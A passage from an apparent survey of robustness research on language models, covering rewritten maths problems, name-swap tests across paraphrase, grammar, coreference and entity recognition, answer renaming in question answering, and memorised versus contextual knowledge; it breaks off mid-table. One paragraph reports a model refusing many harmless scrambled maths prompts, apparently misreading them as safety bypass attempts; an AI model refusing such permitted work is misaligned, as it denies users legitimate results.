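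*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It takes problems that a model solves every time and rewrites them in seven ways. The model's success counts as robust if no type of rewrite lowers its accuracy by more than 10 points, and as spurious if at least one lowers it by 25 or more. One type of rewrite adds a statement that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the correct response is that there is no solution. Like DROP questions with the wrong passage, this tests whether a model still gives its usual answer when the text no longer supports it.

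On GSM8K-style problems with new names and numbers, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that having the model write a program for a computer to run was the least robust method. The paper suggests that models reasoning step by step in words now handle arithmetic at this level reliably, so running a program adds little. Running a program also doesn't correct the error if the model has misread the problem. NAQANet divided the work in the same way, using a network to choose the numbers and a program to add them.

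*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests models on scrambled wording but counts a correct answer as a success instead of a warning sign. The researchers altered problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or alternating the words of two problems. For nearly all of these changes, they told the model the rule so that it could recover the exact original, which nobody can do with certainty after a random shuffle. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused to process many of the altered prompts, possibly because it misclassified them as attempts to get round its safety training.

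Models with downloadable weights lost more, up to 53% on average, and some scored zero when the change split words into single characters. The length limit may have caused part of this loss. Golikov and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens per answer and counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong, so a model that used most of its tokens to unscramble the text could fail a problem it was able to solve.

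## Swapping names in paraphrase, grammar, coreference and entity recognition

If two news sentences about Facebook mean the same thing, replacing "Facebook" with "Microsoft" in both doesn't change that. Researchers can swap the names in a test set this way without changing the correct answers. In *What's in a Name?*, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT models fine-tuned for four tasks. In the task most sensitive to names, 87% of the documents had at least one swap out of 50 that changed the model's output.

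### The best and worst of 50 names

One task was paraphrase detection, which the paper calls NLI. Another was grammar correction, where BERT chooses an edit for each token of a learner's sentence. A third was coreference resolution, which means grouping the expressions in a document that refer to the same person or thing, such as "Chris Hill", "our ambassador" and "he".

For each test example that mentions a suitable name, a program draws 50 random names of the same type. It replaces the original with each one, runs the model and scores the output. The lowest-scoring version goes into a "worst" test set and the highest-scoring version into a "best" one. Stability is the share of examples whose prediction stays the same for every name tried. Company names come from the Fortune 500, and replacement names for people match the gender of the originals.

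The scores below are F-scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. For coreference, they cover only the groups that contain the renamed person.

| Task and type of name | Examples | Original | Worst | Best | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, companies | 218 | 84.8 | 79.9 | 90.0 | 86.8% |
| Grammar, people | 328 | 50.9 | 36.5 | 58.3 | 75% |
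| Grammar, countries | 82 | 47.9 | 32.1 | 51.5 | 63.4% |
| Coreference, people | 210 | 76.5 | 60.9 | 87.9 | 12.9% |

In one paraphrase pair, both sentences report that an executive sits on Facebook's management committee. BERT correctly classified them as equivalent, but not when Facebook was replaced with Microsoft. In a grammar example, a learner mentions countries "such as Greece or Bulgaria" in which the economy "relies merely on tourism". BERT left the verb unchanged, but when the countries were replaced with Oman and Venezuela, it wrongly changed "relies" to "rely". In a coreference example, BERT grouped "Chris Hill our ambassador" with "he". When the ambassador's name was changed to Sam Rusnock, BERT added "Speaker Gingrich", a different man, to the group.

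The problem is not specific to BERT. An older type of grammar model that writes out the corrected sentence scored 42.3 with the original names, 36.7 with the worst names and 45.2 with the best.

### How stability depends on the number of swaps

Suppose that each swap has the same chance $q$ of changing the prediction, independently of the others. After $B$ swaps, the expected stability is

$$S = (1-q)^B$$

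If $q$ is 1%, then $S$ is 90.4% after 10 swaps and 60.5% after 50. The same model would therefore have unstable predictions on about 10% of inputs in a test with 10 swaps and 39% in a test with 50. Stability figures are comparable only if the researchers tried the same number of names.

In practice $q$ differs between inputs, and a few sensitive inputs may account for most of the changes. The average $q$ must then be at least $1 - S^{1/B}$, and it cannot exceed $1 - S$, the share of inputs that changed at all. For paraphrase detection, these limits are 0.3% and 13%, so the published stability is compatible with a random company name changing the answer for one pair in 350 or for one in eight. For coreference, the limits are 4% and 87%. The paper's introduction states that 85% of the coreference examples change "with a single person name change". This is easy to misread, because each altered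 version differs by one name, but an example counts as changed if any of 50 versions changes the answer.

The tasks also differ in how much output a swap can change. A paraphrase model gives one yes-or-no answer per pair, while a coreference model returns many groups for a whole document. A swap altered two groups on average, and about 17 in one document. Some changes are also harmless, as when "Port-Said, Egypt" became "Port-Said, China" and the grammar model only stopped inserting an optional "and". So the gap between 86.8% and 12.9% does not show that coreference models are that much more sensitive to names.

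The samples are also small. Only 218 of the 1,726 paraphrase test pairs name a company in both sentences, and predictions changed for about 29 of them. The stability estimate for the 82 sentences with country names has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

Choosing the worst of 50 outcomes also exaggerates the typical effect of a new name. Balasubramanian and colleagues made ten further copies of each test set with names drawn at random and averaged the scores. Paraphrase detection scored 85.5, grammar correction with people's names 50.0 and coreference 76.4. These were all within a point of the original scores, because the unfamiliar names helped about as much as they hurt. The worst-case scores matter more when someone's name triggers an error or an adversary can pick the name.

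### The exception: SQuAD

The fourth task was question answering on SQuAD, using questions that contain a person's name. BERT's F1 fell only from 82.0 to 81.9. The researchers tried 10 names per question instead of 50, which makes a model look more robust, but this can hardly explain such a small drop. If each swap had a 1% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, taking the worst result of the ten swaps would have lowered F1 by about 8 points.

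The paper does not specify whether 81.9 is the worst of the ten results or their average. If it is the average, SQuAD is not an exception, because random names lowered the coreference model's score by only 0.1 points too. The choice of questions may also have helped the model. When a question contains a person's name, the answer is rarely that name, so the model only has to match the same unfamiliar string in the question and the passage.

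### Explanations that did not work

Balasubramanian and colleagues first suspected that BERT does badly with names that are rare in its fine-tuning data, but on the paraphrase task they found no strong correlation between a name's frequency and BERT's performance. BERT did better with Goldman, which appears in four training pairs, than with Microsoft, which appears in more than 30. It also did better with Facebook, which does not appear at all, than with Microsoft or Google. Pre-training may matter more, but they did not count names in the pre-training text.

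They compared grammar results for names of one, two, and three or more subword tokens, and found no significant difference. A few splits did look harmful. "Tobey" becomes "To" and "##bey", and "Injuin" becomes "In" and "##juin", so each name begins with a token that is usually a preposition. The grammar model deleted "Injuin" from one sentence, perhaps because a preposition would have been wrong there.

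A third possibility was that BERT represents names poorly because it was trained to predict single tokens. SpanBERT, which was trained to predict runs of tokens, reached a stability of 89.9% on paraphrases and 16.2% on coreference. The researchers did not consider this a real improvement. Each gain amounts to about seven examples, so the test could not have detected a modest benefit.

They also searched about 5,000 first names for any that reliably caused errors in grammar correction. The ten most harmful names lowered the score by 1 to 1.5 points on the data used to find them, but by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on other data. Whether a name causes errors therefore seems to depend on the sentence around it.

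These results could occur if the model's scores for competing labels are nearly tied on some inputs, so that almost any small edit can change its prediction. On MultiNLI, about 7% of the labels differed between two fine-tuning runs of the same BERT, even without edits. Testing this explanation would require a control, such as replacing an ordinary word with a synonym, which the study did not include.

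### Averaging over substitute names

The proposed repair needs no retraining. The program finds the name in the input, makes a copy with a name that the model handles well, such as Microsoft or John, and combines the predictions. Let $x$ be the original input, $x_1, \dots, x_k$ the copies, and $t$ the probability that the program identified the name correctly. The combined probability of an answer $y$ is

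$$P_R(y) \propto (1-t)\,P(y \mid x) + t\,\Big(P(y \mid x)\prod_{m=1}^{k} P(y \mid x_m)\Big)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

The second term is a geometric mean. Suppose $t$ is 1 and, for a true paraphrase, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 with the original company name and 0.80 with Microsoft. The geometric means are $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.80} = 0.60$ for "yes" and $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.20} = 0.33$ for "no". After rescaling, "yes" gets 0.64, so the combined prediction is correct where the original was wrong. If the program may have mistaken an ordinary word for a name, $t$ is lower and the original prediction counts for more. Before combining the predictions, the researchers also flatten the probabilities for the original input, because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

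With one substitute name, the scores changed as follows:

| Test set | Paraphrase | Grammar, people | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 84.8 → 85.2 | 50.9 → 51.8 | 76.5 → 76.9 |
| Worst names | 79.9 → 82.7 | 36.5 → 47.1 | 60.9 → 68.3 |
| Best names | 90.0 → 86.9 | 58.3 → 55.4 | 87.9 → 82.6 |
| Random names | 85.5 → 85.5 | 50.0 → 51.5 | 76.4 → 76.8 |

Three substitutes worked about as well as one, so the method roughly doubles the cost of running the model.

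The large gains on the worst names overstate the improvement, because the program had selected those names for hurting the unrepaired model and the researchers apparently did not repeat the search against the repaired one. Almost any change to a model would raise its score on inputs chosen for its failures and lower it on inputs chosen for its successes, which is the pattern in the table. On the random names, which are a fairer test, the improvement was real but modest. The average rose by 1.5 points for grammar and hardly moved on the other tasks, while the standard deviation across the ten random copies fell from 1.05 to 0.70 for grammar and from 1.04 to 0.75 for coreference.

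### Recognising names from different countries

Named-entity recognition models mark the names in a text and label each as a person, place, organisation or something else. In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) looked for systematic differences between groups of names, which a search for the worst single name cannot reveal. They took the test set of CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of English news, and replaced every person's name with the same new one. They repeated this with 20 typical names from each of the 15 most populous countries and averaged the results. A second American set contained names that are harder to recognise, including Native American and African American names and names that are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown.

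The larger BERT's precision (the share of its "person" labels that were right) stayed near 98% throughout, but its recall (the share of names that it found) varied much more. The last column shows results for an older network that reads both words and characters.

| Names | BERT, recall | BERT, F1 | Older network, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 98.1 | 98.2 | 97.6 |
| United States, common | 99.7 | 99.1 | 98.3 |
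| Russia | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.4 |
| India | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Philippines | 94.7 | 96.4 | 98.2 |
| Ethiopia | 90.6 | 94.1 | 97.9 |
| Nigeria | 90.2 | 93.8 | 96.8 |
| United States, difficult | 88.5 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Indonesia | 85.8 | 92.0 | 93.3 |
| Vietnam | 84.2 | 89.8 | 84.5 |

BERT missed about one in six tokens of Vietnamese names, compared with one in 300 for common American names in the same sentences. In the paper's figures, BERT scored lower on names from Vietnam and Indonesia than on names from Ethiopia, Nigeria and the Philippines, although those three are described in the text as BERT's worst countries. On names from those three countries, BERT did worse than both older networks in the study.

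One of the older networks scored 37.8 on "Trinity Washington" and 37.9 on the Vietnamese name "My On". Because each group has only 20 names, one such score lowers the group's average by about three points. Both names consist of words with other uses in English, and the version of BERT in the test converted all text to lower case, so it could not use capital letters to recognize names.

Agarwal and colleagues also replaced people, places and organisations together. BERT's overall F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and to 88.2 with Vietnamese ones, again because of lower recall. The F1 of one of the older networks fell from 91.2 to 73.6 with Vietnamese names. That network labelled "Ha Long Bay" a person in "Bottom team Ha Long Bay", although the word "team" shows that it is an organisation. The researchers suspect that models memorise names, since many names in the CoNLL test set also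 occur in its training set.

### First names of famous people

Names that appear often in a model's training data can also cause errors. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) tested whether language models treat a common first name as a reference to one famous person. Given only "Donald", the largest version of GPT-2 predicted "Trump" as the next word with a probability of 71%. The probability was still 34% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", where the name is unlikely to refer to the president.

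The source of the training text made a large difference. On average across four kinds of prompt, the largest GPT-2, which was trained on web pages, completed the first names of people in the news with their surnames 45% of the time, compared with 5% for the original GPT, which was trained on fiction. GPT-2 also tended to continue "Donald is a" and "Hillary is a" more negatively than the same prompt with most other names. Fame alone doesn't explain this, because "Alice" got the most negative continuations.

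To test whether such associations affect fine-tuned models, Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short question templates about two people of the same gender and swapped the two names. The larger RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SQuAD, changed its choice between the two roles after 9.8% of the swaps, and after 34.6% of those involving "Hillary". This is consistent with the stable SQuAD result because both names here are possible answers, so an association with either can affect the choice. The same encoder changed its choice after only 2.5% of swaps when fine-tuned on WinoGrande, a test of choosing which of two candidates fills a blank. The researchers suggest that WinoGrande's training set weakened the associations because it uses many names generically.

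Names can also affect the ratings that some current models give. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models rated applicants' leadership from short notes containing little evidence. Giving an applicant the exact name of a prominent public figure raised the average rating by 0.22 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a separate sample, the effect appeared again for Gemini, but the evidence for GPT-5.6 Luna was weaker.

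### Name swaps in current models

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) replaced names, places and some cultural nouns with ones from regions that are probably rare in training data, then tested a fine-tuned BERT and GPT-5 on the same altered texts, using about 100 items per task. In entity recognition, the F1 for a sentence changed by an average of 25.1 points for BERT and 22.0 for GPT-5. In a coreference task with two candidates per pronoun, BERT's answers switched between right and wrong on 8% of items, and GPT-5's on 6%. The samples are too small for either difference between the models to be reliable.

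These figures count improvements as well as losses, and the new names were usually easier to recognise than the old ones. GPT-5 also ran with a setting that makes its output vary between runs, so some answers might have changed without any edit. Even a 6% rate would look alarming under the earlier method, because if each of 50 swaps had a 6% chance of changing an answer, about 95% of items would change at least once.

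Rare names remain difficult for some recent models when the context is ambiguous. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, such as the surname Adomite, which resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into two-sentence texts that could be about either a person or a thing, and measured how many of them each model identified as personal names. Flair, in the last row, is a conventional entity tagger.

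| Model | Common first names | All ambiguous names | Mineral-like names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 72% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 81% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.6% | 80% | 61% |
| Flair | 96.5% | 83% | 41% |

Volunteers found these texts hard too. They recognised 66% of a selection of ambiguous names that models often missed, but also mistook 40% of the non-human names for people. Wrong answers here are often reasonable guesses from the spelling, but they still matter for software that removes personal names from documents, since people with unusual names would get less protection.

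*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) concludes that large language models recognise entities instead of recalling memorised labels from CoNLL-2003. Its experiment replaced label names such as "LOC" with arbitrary symbols but left the entities unchanged, so it does not test unfamiliar names.

Name-swap tests need a control, as studies of decisions about people show. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had 11 models make forced choices, such as whether to interview an applicant or approve a loan, and swapped names and other demographic markers. Between 0% and 5% of each model's decisions changed. About 5% changed when the researchers altered only punctuation or replaced a word with a synonym, so the names and other markers had no detectable effect of their own. The researchers tested each model on only about 100 such cases, and zero changes in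 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports higher rates for emergency-room triage, where models assigned patients one of five urgency levels. Replacing a first name with another of the same gender and race changed the level for 9.9% of patients with DeepSeek V3.1 and 18.5% with Gemini 3 Flash. Random variation could account for all of DeepSeek's changes, because it also gave different levels to 11.9% of pairs that should have been identical after the researchers removed the name, age and gender. Gemini's renamed cases ran through a different provider from the originals. With a single provider, changing both name and gender altered only 11.7% of Gemini's decisions, which suggests that the switch of provider caused part of the 18.5%.

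*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), which tests whether models can detect mock politeness, replaced the characters' names throughout 508 multiple-choice questions and left the dialogue and relationships intact. Four models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points, averaged over two sets of new names, and Qwen3.8-Max lost the most. Random variation explains less when the losses are this consistent, because it would have raised accuracy about as often as it lowered it. The models may have been using what they already knew about the characters. They answered with their reasoning mode switched off, and the experiment did not test whether reasoning would have reduced the loss.

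## Renaming the answer in question answering

In *What's in a Name?*, question answering on SQuAD was the exception, since changing a person's name in the question hardly lowered BERT's score. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) renamed the answer instead, on five datasets. Scores on SQuAD again held up well. But on two datasets that pair quiz questions with text from the web, BERT's score fell by about 30% when the answers got ordinary new names and by about 65% when they got random strings of letters.

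### How the program renames an answer

The program first runs a named-entity tagger on the passage and keeps the questions whose answer is a person, an organisation or a political place (a country, state or city). These make up about a quarter of SQuAD's test questions and more than half of those in TriviaQA, one of the two quiz datasets. Next, it finds the parts of the name that it can replace. In "Jack Higgins", the paper's example, these are a male first name and a last name. In an organisation's name, they are place names, proper nouns and very rare words, so a word like "bank" stays. The program then draws a replacement of the same kind for each part. Finally, it replaces the old name with the new one throughout the passage, the question and the answer key. Nothing else changes, so a model that finds the answer from its context should still pick the same place in the text.

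The new names come from three sources. Names from other answers in the same test set are no more unusual for the model than the originals. Database names come mainly from official lists of American first names and surnames and a worldwide list of countries, states and cities. Random strings match the original only in length and capitalisation, and stand in for names from languages that are rare in the training text. For example, "Jack Higgins" might become "Morton Winfrey" using the databases or "Uqlc Zrtopwe" using random strings.

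Yan and colleagues made five renamed copies of each test set and averaged the scores, so their results reflect a typical new name, not the worst of 50. They also checked 30 TriviaQA examples each for people, places and organisations by hand. The program had found the right parts of the name in 28, 28 and 26 of the 30, respectively, and had replaced every mention in 26, 29 and 29. About one renamed person in eight may therefore still appear under the old name, and a model that picked that name would be marked wrong. This could explain some of the loss on people's names, but very little of the loss on places.

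### Results on five datasets

Crowdworkers marked the answer in the passage for SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. SearchQA and TriviaQA rely on distant supervision, in which a program labels a passage as answering a question merely because it contains the answer string. The table gives BERT's exact-match scores on the questions whose answers could be renamed automatically.

| Dataset | Original names | Names from the test set | Database names | Random strings |
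|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

BERT's errors were mostly from choosing a different person, place or thing, rather than from finding the right name and cutting it off in the wrong place. On TriviaQA with the original names, about 18% of its answers had no word in common with the correct one. When random strings replaced the names, this rose to about 65%. The share of answers that overlapped with the correct one but had the wrong boundaries rose only from about 8% to 10%.

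### Distant supervision as a cause

A web page that lists Jack Higgins among bestselling authors contains the right answer to a question about one of his novels, but it may not mention the novel. If many training passages are like this, a model cannot learn to find the answer by reading. Yan and colleagues suggest that it learns to use the name instead. It may rely on what it learned about Higgins in pre-training, or learn to choose "Jack Higgins" whenever the question asks for an author and the name is in the passage. Both methods work on the ordinary test but fail when the passage gives Higgins another name.

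The five datasets differ in many other ways, so the table alone cannot establish this. The test is also flawed, because the test passages of SearchQA and TriviaQA come from the same process and some of them lack the evidence too. No reader could work out a renamed answer from such a passage, so part of BERT's fall from 73.4 to 59.0 comes from questions that can be answered only by already knowing the entity. Human scores on the renamed passages would show how large that part is.

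An experiment that kept the questions fixed supports the explanation better. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained T5 on Natural Questions with passages from a search program, and varied the passages' quality by using lower-ranked results instead of the first. They then tested T5 on passages whose answers they had changed. The less often the training passages contained the right answer, the more often T5 ignored the test passage and gave the old answer from memory. This failure differs from BERT's because T5 writes its answers and the test involved false statements, but the cause seems to be the same.

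### Knowledge of the entity and familiarity of the name

Renaming does two things to a model. It removes whatever the model knew about the entity, and it may also introduce a name unlike those in training. The three sources of names make it possible to separate these effects roughly. For RoBERTa on TriviaQA, the scores are

$$78.6 \;\xrightarrow{\;-10.8\;}\; 67.8 \;\xrightarrow{\;-7.3\;}\; 60.5 \;\xrightarrow{\;-24.9\;}\; 35.6$$

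The first step uses names from the same test set. RoBERTa can no longer use facts such as whom Michelle Obama married, but the new names are still typical of answers in this dataset. Only 2% of their tokens are absent from names in the training passages, compared with 83% for database names and 100% for random strings. The second and third steps therefore mainly measure how well RoBERTa handles unfamiliar names, and they account for three quarters of the total loss.

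| Encoder, on TriviaQA | Original score | Loss of knowledge | Database names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.4 | –14.4 | –8.6 | –25.0 |
| RoBERTa | 78.6 | –10.8 | –7.3 | –24.9 |
| SpanBERT | 79.1 | –10.8 | –5.2 | –11.2 |

The separation works better for people than for places. The program replaces first and last names independently, so "Jack Higgins" usually becomes a name that doesn't belong to any well-known person. But the program can only replace a country with another country. If it replaces France with Iceland, the passage then contains false statements about Iceland, which the model has also learned something about.

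Places were the hardest type. With database names, BERT's score on TriviaQA questions about places fell 36.3 points, from 76.4 to 40.1, compared with drops of 19.0 for people and 16.8 for organisations. Even on HotpotQA, where annotators had marked the answers, BERT lost 11.9 points on places and only 2.3 on people. Yan and colleagues think that the models had seen too few different place names to learn how to treat a new one. TriviaQA's training set has 12,000 of them, compared with 54,000 names of people. An entity tagger they trained on SQuAD passages had the same difficulty, recognising 84% of the original places but only 43% of those from the database. For people, its accuracy fell from 76% to 58%. The program's method may have added to the problem, because it replaces "France" but leaves "French", a clue to a country that the passage no longer names.

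The names' country of origin also made a difference. BERT scored 54.6 on both quiz datasets with American names and about the same with French ones, but only 46.2 on SearchQA and 44.8 on TriviaQA with romanised Chinese names. For RoBERTa and SpanBERT, the gap between American and Chinese names was three to four points. Some Chinese surnames, such as He and An, are also English words, which may partly explain the gap. Among 1,500 American first names, Yan and colleagues found no sign that a name's popularity or its association with one gender mattered.

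Larger encoders scored higher than smaller ones with every kind of name, but lost about as many points when the answer was renamed. On TriviaQA with database names, the smaller BERT lost 23.0 points and the larger one 23.7. The corresponding losses were 18.1 and 19.7 for RoBERTa, and 16.0 and 15.9 for SpanBERT.

### SpanBERT and the masking of whole names

SpanBERT was much more robust to random strings than the other two encoders. *What's in a Name?* had found no real improvement in robustness from replacing BERT with SpanBERT, but the findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things.

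SpanBERT had little advantage in the earlier study, which used real names of companies and people, and it had little with familiar names in the newer study. On TriviaQA, it beat RoBERTa by half a point with names from the test set, by 2.6 points with database names and by 16.3 points with random strings. The advantage also depends on the dataset. On SQuAD, database names lowered the scores of SpanBERT and BERT by similar amounts, 1.9 and 2.4 points.

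The measures also differ. The earlier study counted a document as stable only if the result stayed the same across all 50 names, so an encoder could do better with most names and still fail on nearly every document. On average, new names had barely affected BERT's coreference score, so there was almost nothing for SpanBERT to improve.

Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the rest. In question answering, the renamed entity is the answer, and the model has to find where it begins and ends. SpanBERT's pre-training included a similar task, predicting hidden runs of tokens from the tokens on either side. A paraphrase model only has to answer yes or no. But the task cannot be the whole explanation, because coreference also involves finding spans, and there SpanBERT's score fell by 14.3 points with the worst names, not much less than BERT's 15.6.

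Yan and colleagues tested whether the choice of hidden tokens matters by continuing SpanBERT's pre-training for 8,000 steps on the same kind of text, with a different masking rule each time. Hiding single random tokens, as BERT's training does, lowered the later score on SearchQA with random strings from 41.5 to 34.8. Hiding a whole name half of the time and a random span of tokens the other half raised the score on TriviaQA with random strings from 51.9 to 55.5, and on SearchQA with database names from 57.9 to 59.3. These gains are modest, and some were not statistically significant. The random-string scores vary by two or three points between training runs. On SQuAD, every masking rule slightly lowered the scores.

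### African names in SQuAD 2.0

Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, found that 90% of the most frequent cities and countries in SQuAD 2.0 were in Europe or the Americas. They built AfriSQuAD2, a version of the SQuAD 2.0 development set with African names from the knowledge base Wikidata. Their program replaced the names of people, countries, cities, other locations, organisations and nationalities throughout each passage and its title, questions and answers. For people, it used only second or third names because many first names were English.

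| Encoder | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.6 → 74.4 | 80.8 → 79.3 |
| RoBERTa | 80.4 → 78.1 | 85.1 → 81.6 |
| DeBERTa | 83.8 → 80.3 | 88.1 → 84.1 |

The losses in exact match are small, and in all three pairs the larger version lost more points than the smaller one. The smaller BERT has the lowest score and the smallest loss. Siro and Ajayi's own figures therefore do not support their claims that the smaller BERT was the most vulnerable and that large models were less affected.

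The totals understate the change because gains on unanswerable questions partly offset losses on answerable ones. Half of the questions in the development set have no answer in the passage. The larger BERT's score rose from 82.3 to 87.1 on these and fell from 79.4 to 71.5 on the rest. The new names made it more likely to respond that there was no answer. In a sample that Siro and Ajayi checked, BERT wrongly gave this response to 40% of the answerable questions.

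They identify people as the hardest type. However, the larger BERT recovered 1.3 of the 1.5 points it had lost when they kept the original organisations and renamed everything else, but only 0.8 when they kept the original people. Keeping the original cities lowered the score by a further 0.8 points, so differences of this size may be noise. The experiment also lacks a comparison with unfamiliar names from elsewhere. BERT lost 2.4 points when the answers in SQuAD were replaced with American names, so the losses here may have nothing to do with Africa.

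### Passages that contradict memorised facts

Longpre and colleagues changed answers in order to make passages false. One passage explains that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They replaced Germany with Taiwan and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. T5 still answered "Germany". Using only questions that a model had answered correctly before the change, they counted how often it gave the original answer ($p_o$) and how often the substitute ($p_s$), and defined a memorisation ratio:

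$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

For T5 trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 27% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training and 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. The knowledge that overrode the passage therefore came mostly from fine-tuning. On questions with answers seen in training, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% with 11 billion.

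RoBERTa, which can only copy from the passage, could not answer "Germany" once the word was gone, and its ratio was close to zero. But on at least 15% of the questions it had previously got right, it now gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute. Of 40 such answers, 26 were unrelated pieces of the passage and 10 matched part of the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". Some of the substitutions were faulty. Human graders found the expected answer in 91% of the original passages and 82% of the altered ones. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) cites a similar finding that swapping entities can make a passage ungrammatical, which can lower scores by itself.

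Adding altered passages to the training data largely stopped T5 from giving memorised answers. With about a quarter more examples, the ratio on questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered questions rose from 32.9% to 40.0% where the answer was new to the model, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on a separate set of news questions. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, as expected of a model that memorises less. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides substituted passages for the same kind of training, but its program does not update pronouns or abbreviations, so a passage may still refer to a woman as "she" after replacing her name with a man's.

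### When using such knowledge is reasonable

A person in a quiz will use the knowledge that Jack Higgins wrote thrillers, and a model can reasonably do the same. Such knowledge helps when the passage doesn't contain the answer and the user wants the true one. Relying on it is a fault when the user wants the answer given in a particular document, or when the facts have changed since the model was trained. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of Argentina, the football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model should accept a passage reporting that result. They add that it should also resist false statements planted in its input, but a model trained before the final may be unable to distinguish the two.

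When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number in a passage with the name of a person, place or organisation, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training. They count this as memorisation, but an implausible passage is a reason to trust memory, and most people would probably do the same.

On this view, the first 10.8 points of RoBERTa's decline come mostly from losing help beyond the passage, so its original score overstated how much it got from reading. The other 32.2 points are harder to excuse, because in those steps the passage contains as much evidence about the answer as before and only the spelling of a name has become stranger.

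### Invented names and large language models

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested nine language models on questions about Wikipedia introductions to famous topics, then on the same texts with invented names, numbers and dates. They used 100 texts, each with 12 questions and ten invented versions. Rules kept each version coherent, so that the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties. All nine models did worse on the invented versions, by between 1.3 and 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. When it answered correctly on the original text, it was wrong on the invented version 5.5% of the time. When it answered correctly on the invented version, it was wrong on the original only 2.1% of the time, whereas chance alone would have made the two rates similar.

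The models rarely repeated the original fact, which made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to the reasoning questions whose answers had changed. One model, OLMo 3, did not lose more accuracy on texts whose names were more frequent in its training data. All nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points on these reasoning questions, although their overall accuracy on the invented texts ranged from 66% to 92%. Familiarity may have helped them all equally, but their losses would also be similar if a few altered texts no longer supported their new answers, because every model would fail on those.

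Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, got the opposite result. They generated two matching sets of documents, one about real entities and one about invented ones, and asked questions that required combining facts from several documents. When given the right documents, GPT-5-mini scored 88.1 F1 on real names and 90.1 on invented ones, and the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 73.6 and 82.8. Gu and colleagues suggest that knowledge about real entities distracted the models from the text. Replacing the names may also have lowered scores. Gu and colleagues generated the documents with invented names first and then put in the real ones, whereas Tighidet and colleagues started from real texts, and in both studies the models did better on the original version.

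The models scored much higher with real names than with invented ones when they had to find the documents themselves. With a single search, GPT-5-mini scored 49.8 on real names and 24.4 on invented ones. The search, which also relied on a language model, found 56% of the necessary documents for real names and 45% for invented ones.

Language models seem to have little trouble with false statements when they only have to restate them. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak topics and asked them to turn the facts into sentences. Some lists were true, and in others a program had swapped the entities. A language model graded how faithful the sentences were to the list on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.49 for true facts and 4.44 for false ones. With a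 second grader, which agreed less well with people, the gap was three to four times as large. The models still occasionally corrected a false fact. For example, Llama 4 Scout was told that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013 but wrote 1620.

Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, as T5 had. But rewording the question alone could shift the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points, as it did for Qwen3-14B. All 31 models were more likely to accept the false claim when a fluent paragraph elaborated on it.

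## Training on one commonsense benchmark and testing on another

Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, fine-tuned a RoBERTa system separately on each of five commonsense benchmarks, then tested every resulting model on all five without altering the test questions. They reasoned that a model with common sense should not lose much accuracy when it moves from one commonsense benchmark to another. Accuracy fell in all 20 cross-benchmark tests, by between 5 and 46 points.

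### Five benchmarks and 25 scores

| Benchmark | What the model chooses | Options | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
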